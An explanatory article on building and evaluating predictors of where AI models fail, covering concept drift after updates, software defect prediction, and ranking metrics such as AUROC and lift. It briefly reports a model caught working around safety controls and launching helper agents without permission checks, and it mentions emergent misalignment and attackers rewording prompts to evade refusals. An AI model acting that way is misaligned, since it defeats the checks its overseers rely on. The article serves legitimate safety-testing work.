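# Predicting Where AI Models Will Fail, and Why the Predictions Go Out of Date

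## What a failure predictor is and what can change under it

A failure predictor is a statistical model that estimates, from an input alone, how likely an AI model is to fail on that input. Testers build failure predictors because they cannot try every input, since a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, accepts any text as a prompt. Each trial costs money, a person or a second model has to grade the response, and most responses are fine. Testers who can predict where a model is likely to fail find more failures on the same budget. In prioritised testing, the tester ranks the inputs by their estimated chance of failure and tests them in that order until the budget runs out.

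Failures are rarer in some models than in others. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety-test prompts to two small models. Qwen 2.5 7B gave an unsafe response 7.5% of the time and Gemma 3n E4B only 0.63%, so a tester would have to grade about 160 randomly chosen Gemma responses to find an unsafe one. Some behaviours of larger models are far rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching helper agents without permission checks, in fewer than one completion in ten thousand.

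Running AI agents, which take many steps on each task, is also expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of up to $2,270 for running one model once through 517 software tasks, and a team pays again after each change to the prompt, the surrounding software or the model. The run costs at most a little over $4 a task, and human review of the results may cost more. Reviewers in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, spent a mean of 109 minutes on a single model output, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026).

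### Target model, failure label, failure predictor

The target model is the particular version of the AI model under test. For the purpose of prediction, a change to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a user's message) or the filters makes a new version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic puts extra safeguards around Fable that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, so Mythos may answer a question about a pathogen that is blocked on Fable. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

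The failure label $y_v(x)$ is 1 if version $v$ fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Judgments about what counts as a failure are noisy. One of the Broadwaters graded 200 responses by hand, and the automated judge's labels matched 80% of those grades. A predictor trained on such labels will reproduce some of the judge's mistakes as well as predict the model's.

The label also depends partly on chance. LLMs choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. If the chance of failure on one run is $p$, then $N$ runs will all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 22% chance of passing 150. Broadwater and Broadwater found that 771 prompts failed at least once in five runs on Qwen, and 1,554 did in a separate set of 150 runs, although the overall rate of unsafe responses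 hardly changed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues on similar grounds that what matters for deployment is how often a failure occurs in realistic use, since almost anything can occur once.

A failure predictor therefore estimates a probability, $P_v(y=1\mid x)$, before the target model runs. Many researchers call such a predictor an "assessor", a name that Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced in *Training on the Test Set*. They defined it as an estimator $\hat{R}(r\mid\pi,\mu)$ of the result $r$ that a system with profile $\pi$ will obtain in situation $\mu$, and proposed that every deployed AI system come with one. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) stress that an assessor is separate from the target and needs none of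 its output, which would let an independent auditor build one. Most assessors in this literature predict success, so the chance of failure is one minus the assessor's score.

The predictor can be quite simple. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compares a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) that uses ratings of each task's demands with a fine-tuned language model that uses the task's text. EarlyEval instead monitors an agent's run and halts it once the outcome looks certain. This shortens runs, but it can't be used to choose which runs to start.

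Prompts seem to carry usable information about failure. Broadwater and Broadwater took the prompts that had passed all five runs on Qwen, ranked them with a trained predictor, and found 25.4% of the later failures in the top tenth of the list, where a random tenth would hold 10%. That is a useful gain, but about three quarters of those failures were further down the list. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard* that training a predictor requires a record of successes and failures specific to each LLM, so it has to be collected again for each new one.

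### Concept drift and input shift

Two things determine the failures a tester will meet: which inputs arrive, and how the target model fares on each. In symbols,

$$P_v(x,y) = P(x)\,P_v(y\mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ and $P_v(y\mid x)$ gives version $v$'s chance of failing or passing on it. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift in general as any change in this joint distribution between two points in time. They call a change in $P(y\mid x)$ "real concept drift" and a change in $P(x)$ "virtual drift", for which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records a further name, "data drift". Here concept drift means a change in which inputs fail, with the inputs themselves unchanged. Input shift means a change in which inputs arrive, with the target model unchanged.

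Suppose 90% of a model's prompts are about programming and 10% are about drug doses, and the model fails on 1% of the programming prompts and 20% of the dose prompts. Its base rate, the share of all prompts it fails on, is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A decent predictor ranks the dose prompts highest for risk of failure.

Now the developer retrains the model on medical text. The failure rate on dose prompts drops to 2%, while the rate on programming prompts rises to 3%. This change in how often each kind of prompt fails is called concept drift. The base rate is still 2.9%, so a dashboard that tracks only the total misses the change. But the old ranking is now in the wrong order, and a tester who follows it will find fewer failures than one who picks prompts at random.

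If a hospital adopts the original model, unchanged, and half of all prompts now concern doses, the base rate rises to 10.5%. This is input shift. The predictor still ranks prompts as well as before, but the tester's estimate of how many failures to expect is too low. Input shift can also make the scores themselves unreliable. If the hospital's staff write in a language that was rare in the old pool, the predictor's scores for their prompts are close to guesses, even though the target model has not changed.

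Updates to real models have had effects like those of the made-up retraining. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four model families. From the older GPT release to the newer one, the success rate of attacks combining images with text rose by 18%, and that of text-only attacks fell by 4%.

A tester can spot the hospital by reading the incoming prompts. Retraining leaves no trace in the prompts, and methods for handling this kind of drift typically rely, as Gama and colleagues note, on feedback about how well the predictions are doing. For a failure predictor, that feedback means running the new version and grading its responses, which is the expense the predictor was there to avoid. *RADE* (2026) proposes a basic check for use after each update, the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

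$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses, such as answering or abstaining. A wrong dose and a right dose are both answers, however, so the statistic misses that kind of change unless the tester also scores correctness.

### Why a filter for malicious prompts can last longer

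Predicting whether a model will fail on a prompt is different from predicting whether the prompt is malicious. A sound model refuses a malicious prompt and so does not fail on it, while a model can give a dangerous answer to an innocent question about a drug dose. A failure prediction can also go out of date when the model changes. A request for help with making nerve gas is malicious whichever model receives it, but whether a model provides that help depends on the version.

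Companies already use filters based on the first kind of label. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which it now allows. The filter's task therefore stayed nearly the same, but the failure label changed with the underlying model. Without the extra safeguards, the new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

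Filters also go out of date, but for different reasons. Attackers find new wordings, and companies change what they want blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. A new version of the target can make the labels behind a failure predictor false, but it does not by itself do this to a filter's labels.

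The number of labels that a version change falsifies varies widely. Across four generations of Google's Gemma models, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4–7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. By contrast, *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that grade search results and found that the step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of what the older version could do. That figure is for one prompt, and another produced much higher losses across version changes in nearly every model family.

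### What software defect prediction offers, and where it differs

Software engineers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Their budgets for checking code are limited and bugs cluster in certain parts of a program, so even an imperfect predictor is useful if it shows where to apply slower and more expensive methods, as Menzies (2025) explains in *Retrospective*. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes both traditional defect predictors, which rank files, and "just-in-time" predictors, which rank individual code changes as developers submit them. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), just-in-time predictors typically use the number of lines a change adds or deletes, how widely it spreads across files, whether it fixes an earlier defect, and how experienced its author is.

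Meta uses such a predictor, the Diff Risk Score, on every code change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its purpose with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents. Researchers have asked since the 2000s how predictors age and whether they transfer between projects. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) cites studies of drift from 2006 and 2009.

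Software defect prediction closely resembles AI testing in the two ways that matter most here: inspection is limited, and the thing being inspected keeps changing. Both also have noisy labels. In most defect studies, the labels are noisy because researchers infer which change caused a bug from the later change that fixed it.

The largest difference is in how visible a change is. A code change is local, and an engineer can read the altered lines, which the predictor's inputs also describe. Retraining alters weights throughout a model, and nobody can tell from those weights which prompts are affected. The prompt contains no record of the change either, so a predictor that takes only the prompt as input gives it the same score before and after an update. The predictor's builder can avoid this by also supplying a description of the model version, such as the profile $\pi$ in Hernández-Orallo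 and colleagues' definition.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples, can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an aligned model that, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, praised dictators and suggested crimes in reply to questions on other subjects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on outdated bird names led a model to behave more broadly as if it were the nineteenth century. Researchers picked these datasets for their odd effects, so the results do not show what a routine update does. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) observes that developers usually evaluate a change against its intended purpose, which means they can easily miss a side effect elsewhere.

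Many software defects arise from the way altered code interacts with the code around it. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) gives this as a reason why looking at the altered lines alone is not enough. Changing software therefore differs from retraining a model only in degree, though the difference is large.

AI failures can be much rarer than software defects, so a predictor of AI failures often has far fewer positive examples to train on. In the 20 open-source projects that Chitsazian and colleagues studied, between 21% and 47% of code changes were defective, compared with the 0.63% of Gemma's responses that were unsafe. However, an AI tester can get labels immediately by running the model, while software teams wait for defects to surface. Chitsazian and colleagues cite delays ranging from a day to more than eleven years.

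### Four changes a predictor may meet

A tester may apply a predictor built for one model to another, such as a rival company's. $P_v(y\mid x)$ is then a different function from the start, and the new model's users may also send different prompts.

An update replaces one version of the target with the next. It brings concept drift, but the developer knows the date of the update, unlike in the general setting that Gama and colleagues study, where drift comes without warning. Outside customers of a hosted model may not know the date.

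A patch is an update aimed at the failures that the predictor helped to find. It mostly affects inputs at the top of the ranking, because those are the ones the tester ran. If the patch succeeds, the inputs with the highest scores become false alarms, while failures on low-ranked inputs that nobody ran may remain.

An adapting attacker changes $P(x)$ on purpose, unlike ordinary users, who drift towards new topics without thinking about the tests. When the model refuses some prompts, the attacker looks for others that it will not refuse. Developers therefore have to update their test sets. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic reports updating its multi-turn evaluations, which span several exchanges, to keep pace with evolving adversarial behaviour. When the developer also patches the model in response to attacks, both factors of $P(x)P_v(y\mid x)$ change at once.

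## Building a predictor and measuring its ranking

A failure predictor learns from a table with one row per prompt. Each row holds a label for whether the model failed and a set of features, which are numbers that describe the prompt. Given enough rows, a standard classification algorithm can learn to estimate the chance of failure on a new prompt. The builder must choose the labels, the features, the algorithm and which rows to hold back for testing. People are bad at making these predictions unaided. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who built the PredictaBoard benchmark, cite a forecasting game in which players predicted whether GPT-4 would answer correctly and did barely better than random guessing.

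### Choosing the labels and the grader

Labels are easiest to get when the task has an answer key. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected existing records of how 41 language models had answered the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* also covers open-ended questions, for which an LLM grades the answers. To keep the grading reliable, the researchers left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones.

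Answer keys contain mistakes too. The same researchers had GPT-4o rate how accurate each key was, and a computer scientist then reviewed 50 of the keys with the lowest rating. *General Scales* reports that the reviewer agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not decide in the other 62%. No predictor can get a perfect score against labels like these, because some of the recorded failures are errors in the key.

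A test suite can grade code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, sampled ten programs per problem from each of two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests. They then asked each model whether its own program was correct, Yes or No, and recorded whether that answer was right as a second label.

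The verdicts were poor. Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of its programs on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, but only 40% passed. Across all the test sets, the two models' verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 57–74%, where a coin flip scores 50%. A tester who let these models grade themselves would train the predictor on many wrong labels.

When failures are rare, collecting enough of them to train a predictor takes a lot of grading. Campos and colleagues fitted their simplest trained predictor on 512 passing and 512 failing programs, which were easy to collect because their models failed often. A tester whose model fails on 2% of prompts would have to run and grade about 25,600 random prompts to collect 512 failures, all before the predictor saved any work.

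### Signals available before the run

A tester can compute some signals before the target model produces any output. Ranking prompts by these signals saves the cost of both running and grading the prompts that are left untested. Other signals, such as the probability the model gave to its answer, come from the output itself, so the tester must run every prompt before ranking them and saves only the cost of grading. The difference hardly matters for an image classifier, because running it costs almost nothing and most of the expense is human labeling. It matters more for an agent that works through a long software task, because the run may account for most of the cost.

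PredictaBoard excludes predictors that read the target's output. Pacchiardi and colleagues object to the wasted computation and also worry about manipulation. Training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive, and those answers might mislead a predictor that reads them, just as they mislead people.

The simplest features come from the prompt's text. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four kinds of embedding, from counts of short word sequences to a commercial OpenAI model. They fitted three classifiers on each: two versions of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. With 41 target models, this made 492 pairs of model and predictor.

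The team scored each pair by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random failing input above a random passing one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most pairs scored close to that, and a few reached about 0.7. No embedding was consistently better than the others, and small language models the team fine-tuned for the same job did worse.

*General Scales* replaces the raw text with ratings of what a question demands. Using a written rubric, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. On the knowledge scales, roughly a tenth as many people could answer a question at each level as at the level below. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Five people rated a sample of 900 cases, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with one another.

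The researchers trained a random forest on the 19 numbers for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared each forest with a random forest on text embeddings and with a fine-tuned Llama model that reads the question. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

| Where the test questions come from | Rated demands | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
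|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks also used in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicted as well as the rated demands, but it took 300 GPU hours for each target model, while the predictor using rated demands took four seconds on a laptop. On new benchmarks, the embeddings had no predictive value. They scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, which is worse than picking questions at random.

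The rated demands held up best, though their AUROC fell considerably on reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute the drop to training data that lacked many combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, so the shortage of hard questions has probably become a bigger problem since.

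Rating also costs money, because each scale takes a separate GPT-4o call with written reasoning, and the whole battery needed 289,944 ratings. A tester who wants to skip some runs of a cheap chatbot could easily spend more on ratings than those runs would have cost. The method makes more sense when runs are long or an expert has to grade the results. Using fewer scales lowers the cost, and *General Scales* reports that six chosen scales predict nearly as well as the full set.

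Language models can also supply signals by processing the prompt without answering it. At each point in the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a tester can check how expected each actual token was. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, turned these probabilities into features. One is surprisal,

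$$\mathrm{SPR}(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

which is high when the token $t_i$ is unlikely after the tokens before it. Another is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. The guess behind the method is that odd patterns in these numbers mark places where the model is likely to misread the sentence.

Mi and colleagues tried it on five datasets of figurative language, where seven models of up to 14 billion parameters had to tell literal from non-literal uses. They scored the predictors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that fail) with recall (the share of failures that the predictor flags) on a scale from 0 to 100. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, a baseline that used only the average log probability scored zero on four of the five datasets because it caught none of the failures. A small neural network using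 the new features raised those four scores to between 6 and 34. Measuring the idiom or metaphor separately raised them to between 12 and 40, but this requires someone to mark the phrase in advance, and incoming prompts aren't marked.

Some of the high F1 scores are weak evidence that a predictor can rank inputs. On one dataset, every baseline scored 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B. A predictor that flags every input, and so doesn't rank them at all, would get the same score if the model fails on about 98% of them.

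Testers who have the target's weights can also use its hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a hidden state as input. Campos and colleagues recorded Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A probe on that state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.891, whether the program would pass. Waiting for the finished code raised the AUROC only to 0.895. Waiting helped much more with gpt-oss, raising the AUROC from 0.720 to 0.864.

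These are the best results for any signal that doesn't require the run, but they come from one study of two models. Getting them also requires access that customers of a hosted model don't have. Input likelihoods are a little easier to get, if the company returns the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

### Signals that need the output

Uncertainty-based test ranking is the established method for neural network classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed classes. For each input the network outputs a probability for every class, and the tester puts the inputs with the least decided outputs first. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, describe the usual scores. MaxP is simply the highest class probability, and Margin is the gap between the top two. DeepGini is

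$$\mathrm{Gini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i(x)^2,$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$ out of $C$ classes. Suppose a network gives one photo 0.50 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", and gives another 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The Gini scores are 0.545 and 0.039, so the tester labels the first photo first. Someone still has to look at the photo to find out whether the network was wrong. The saving is in labels, because the network has already run on everything.

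All these scores rank confident mistakes too low. If the second photo shows a dog, it sits near the bottom of the list and the tester never gets to it. FAST tries to correct this by switching off internal features that contribute little to the network's right answers, which is meant to lower its confidence in the wrong ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, approach the same weakness from another side. Their method, DuFP, compares a test input's internal features with those of the training examples. An input gets a high ambiguity score if a rival class is nearly as plausible as the predicted one, and a high atypicality score if few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby. DuFP rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

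$$s(x) = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{amb}}(x) + \lambda\,s_{\text{atyp}}(x).$$

A confident mistake on a strange input, which Margin would miss, can still get a high score through the second term.

Li and colleagues measured rankings by APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which is high when failures come early in the list. For a base rate $b$ and no tied scores, the definition works out as

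$$\text{APFD} = (1-b)\cdot\text{AUROC} + \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

A random order has an APFD of 50% whatever the base rate of failures, $b$. The best possible score is $1-b/2$, which is only 75% if half the inputs fail. When failures are rare, APFD is almost the same as AUROC.

Across four image and two text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version, DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of 18 settings. Two simple scores, entropy and Margin, did surprisingly well, with a better average rank than most of the newer, more computation-heavy methods, including FAST, whose lead developer is an author of the comparison. But their scores fell sharply on adversarial data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos, entropy scored 83.9% on clean images and 52.0%, barely better than a random order, when half the images came from attacks designed to fool the network. DuFP scored 87.5% and 66.8%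 on the same two sets. On attacked news articles, the two methods scored within one point of each other, at about 76%.

A chatbot doesn't choose its answer from a short list of classes, so testers need a substitute for class probabilities. Campos and colleagues asked the model whether its program was correct and used the probability of Yes. They also tried measuring agreement between several sampled programs. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, agreement was no better than chance (0.504) at predicting which problems the model would solve, while the probability of Yes reached 0.877. Agreement did about as well as the other methods on BigCodeBench, but it requires several runs per problem.

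### Choosing the classifier and splitting the data

The choice of classifier matters less than the features and the training data. In *General Scales*, a random forest trained in four seconds did as well as a fine-tuned language model. In PredictaBoard, XGBoost was no better than logistic regression and gave less reliable probabilities. Mi and colleagues found that a small neural network scored higher than logistic regression on the larger target models, but its scores were still low.

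How the builder splits the data can change the result much more. Builders usually shuffle all the rows, train on most of them and test on the rest. This lets the predictor succeed by recognising where a question comes from. If the target fails 90% of the time on one benchmark and 10% of the time on another of equal size, a predictor that knows only which benchmark each question belongs to gets an AUROC of 0.90.

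This probably explains part of the gap between the embedding results in the two benchmark studies. *General Scales* mixes benchmarks on which GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27% to 99%, and its embedding predictors scored about 0.8 when the test questions came from familiar tasks. PredictaBoard shuffles the questions of a single exam, where recognising the source helps much less, and most of its embedding predictors were near chance. When *General Scales* held back whole benchmarks for testing, its embedding predictors also fell to chance.

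Campos and colleagues found the same effect at a smaller scale. They kept all programs for a problem on the same side of the split, so that no predictor was trained on a test problem. They also computed AUROC separately for pairs of programs written for the same problem. The probe on Qwen3-Coder's prompt scored 0.891 overall but only 0.514 on those pairs, which is near chance because every program for a problem starts from the same prompt. The probes that had access to the finished program did little better, at 0.55 and 0.62. They had mostly learned which problems are hard for the model, which helps in deciding which prompts to test but not in choosing the best of ten answers to the same prompt.

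Next they trained the probes on one programming language and tested them on another. The score of a probe on the hidden state after the finished program fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder, and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. The score of the model's own probability of Yes, which involves no training on labels, hardly changed, going from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss. So on gpt-oss, training on labels gave no advantage once the language changed. The probe on the prompt alone, which can be used without generating the program, fell from 0.891 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder.

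Predictions of whether Qwen3-Coder's programs were correct transferred to a new benchmark better than predictions of whether its verdicts were right. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench to predict program correctness scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. For verdicts, the same transfer lowered the score from 0.699 to 0.480.

Campos and colleagues also tested a probe restricted to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They found that part by copying pieces of the hidden state from one program's evaluation into another's and checking whether the answer flipped. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe kept more of its accuracy on verdicts when the programming language changed, scoring 0.728 against the ordinary probe's 0.668. It showed no such advantage on gpt-oss.

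The test rows should differ from the training rows in the way that future prompts will differ from past ones. If the prompts will come from new customers, the builder should hold back all the rows from some customers. If the prompts will change over time, the builder should train on older data and test on newer data. If the predictor is meant for unseen models, the builder should test it on models left out of training.

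### AUROC, recall at budget and lift

AUROC compares every failing input with every passing one. If $F$ is the set of failing inputs, $G$ the set of passing ones and $s(x)$ the predicted chance of failure, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|G|}\sum_{f\in F}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbf{1}\left[s(f) > s(g)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the failing input has the higher score and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts one half. It describes the whole ranking, from top to bottom. A tester with a limited budget only runs the top.

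Three other measures describe that top part. Recall at budget is the share of all failures that the tester finds by testing as many inputs as the budget allows. Precision is the share of those tested inputs that fail. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is how many times as many failures the tester finds as a random sample of the same size would contain on average.

Take a pool of 10,000 prompts, of which 200 make the target model fail. The base rate is 2%. The tester can afford 1,000 runs, and the 1,000 highest-ranked prompts turn out to contain 160 failures. Then

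$$\text{recall} = \frac{160}{200} = 80\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{160}{1{,}000} = 16\%, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{16\%}{2\%} = 8.$$

A random 1,000 prompts would have contained about 20 failures, or one in every 50. The tester instead finds one failure for about every six prompts run. The other 9,000 prompts still contain 40 failures, one in every 225.

Lift also equals recall divided by the share of the pool that the tester runs, which here is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. When the tester runs 10% of the pool, lift can't exceed 10, because recall can't exceed 100%. The formula makes published figures easy to compare. Meta's code-review setting (60% ÷ 10%) has a lift of 6, and the Broadwaters' ranking of prompts for Qwen 2.5 (25.4% ÷ 10%) has a lift of about 2.5.

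Li and colleagues use a slightly different measure for small budgets. They divide the number of failures found by the budget or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 runs and 200 failures, this is the same as recall. With 100 runs, it becomes precision, so a tester who finds 100 failures in 100 runs gets a perfect score even though another 100 remain.

### Why a good AUROC can still find few failures

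Suppose that, in the same pool of 10,000, the predictor ranks 1,000 passing prompts first and all 200 failing prompts directly below them. Each failing prompt outranks 8,800 of the 9,800 passing ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the tester stops after running the top 1,000 prompts and so finds no failures.

Real rankings are seldom that unlucky. More typically, the scores of failing and passing prompts follow bell curves of the same width, with the failing prompts' curve centred on a higher score. The AUROC then determines how many of the 200 failures the tester can expect to find.

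| AUROC | Failures found in 100 runs | Failures found in 1,000 runs | Lift at 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 11 | 57 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 0.84 | 30 | 106 | 5.3 |
| 0.94 | 64 | 160 | 8 |

The best predictors in PredictaBoard reach an AUROC of about 0.70. Predictions from the rated demands in *General Scales* reach 0.75 on new benchmarks and 0.84 on familiar tasks. The worked example, with its 160 failures, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94, higher than any of the language-model predictors above achieved. At an AUROC of 0.75, the tester in that example would miss almost two thirds of the failures.

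Rarer failures make each one more expensive to find, and AUROC doesn't register this at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues count that as an advantage, because it lets them compare predictors across target models with different accuracies. For a tester it hides the cost. In the worked example the top 1,000 includes 80% of the failing prompts and 840 of the 9,800 passing ones, or 8.6%. Precision follows from these two rates and the base rate $b$:

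$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.80\,b}{0.80\,b + 0.086\,(1-b)}.$$

If the base rate drops to 0.1% and the predictor separates failures from passes just as well, precision falls from 16% to 0.9%, so the tester runs 108 prompts for each failure found. At a base rate of 0.01%, the tester runs more than 1,000. AUROC stays at 0.94 and recall at 80% in both cases.

Most of the evidence for these predictors comes from the easier end of that range. In *General Scales*, GPT-4o answered 29% of the exam-style questions wrong and o1 16%, but these figures don't measure unsafe behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect their framework to work for safety scores too, but they tested it only on right and wrong answers.

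Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, a predictor that never forecasts a failure is 98% accurate. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *General Scales* work, reports an accuracy of about 88% for predicting GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Always forecasting success would be 71% accurate for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama, because those are the shares of questions they answered correctly. The 88% is also close to the two models' AUROCs in *General Scales*, 0.88 and 0.87, but AUROC is a different measure from accuracy.

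To rank prompts, a predictor only needs to get the order of their probabilities right. A tester who also wants to forecast the number of failures in the pool needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 5% of the prompts with a score of 5% do fail. *General Scales* measures the average gap between predicted and actual rates. The gap for the predictor based on rated demands was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks, while the gap for the fine-tuned Llama was 12 points on new benchmarks. A four-point error is a good result for a model that fails on a quarter of its questions, but if the model fails on only 2%, the error is twice the rate the tester wants to estimate.

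The bottom of the ranking matters to anyone who wants to use the model only where it is reliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how many questions a predictor could approve while keeping the target's error rate on them below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of predictor and target did well, partly because the target models were right on up to 75% of all questions. At 10% and 5% the approved share dropped sharply, and at stricter limits it was close to zero for every predictor they tried.

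## Applying a predictor to a project or model it was not trained on

A newly released AI model has no record of past failures to train a predictor on, just as a new software project has no bug history. Software engineers have therefore tried to predict defects in one project with a predictor trained on others. This is called cross-project prediction, and it has worked less often than they hoped.

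### How often a borrowed predictor works

Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), used 28 datasets from 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer, Eclipse and SQL Server. For each of 622 pairs of datasets, they trained a predictor on one and tested it on the other. They excluded pairs that would have used a later version of a program to predict an earlier one. The features measured how much of the code had changed, how complex it was and how many bugs were found before release, all relative to the code's size. A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all at least 0.75. Only 21 pairs, or 3.4%, succeeded.

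The standard was strict. Zimmermann and colleagues list six kinds of predictor that Microsoft researchers had earlier trained and tested within a single project, and only two had both precision and recall above 0.75. A predictor can also hardly reach a precision of 0.75 on a project with few defects, even if its ranking is good. The 3.4% therefore covers only the borrowed predictors that did very well, and some of the other 601 may still have beaten a random order. In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) replicated 24 later methods and found that their predictions also seldom reached 0.75 on all three measures.

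For the best-known pair of programs in the 2009 experiment, prediction worked in only one direction. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 0.76, but one trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, with a precision of 0.54. Both programs are web browsers of roughly similar size, written largely in C and C++.

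Zimmermann and colleagues did not determine the cause, but the cut-off is a likely explanation. A predictor flags a file when the file's features pass levels learned from the training project. If defective files in Internet Explorer had changed a great deal and those in Firefox had changed less, the Internet Explorer predictor would flag almost nothing in Firefox, and about half of the few files it did flag might well be defective. Its ranking of Firefox's files could still be useful, because recall at a fixed cut-off is a poor measure of how well the files are ranked. Across all the pairs, the group with the highest recall, 0.728, consisted of those in which the target had more pre-release bugs for its size than the training project, which fits this explanation.

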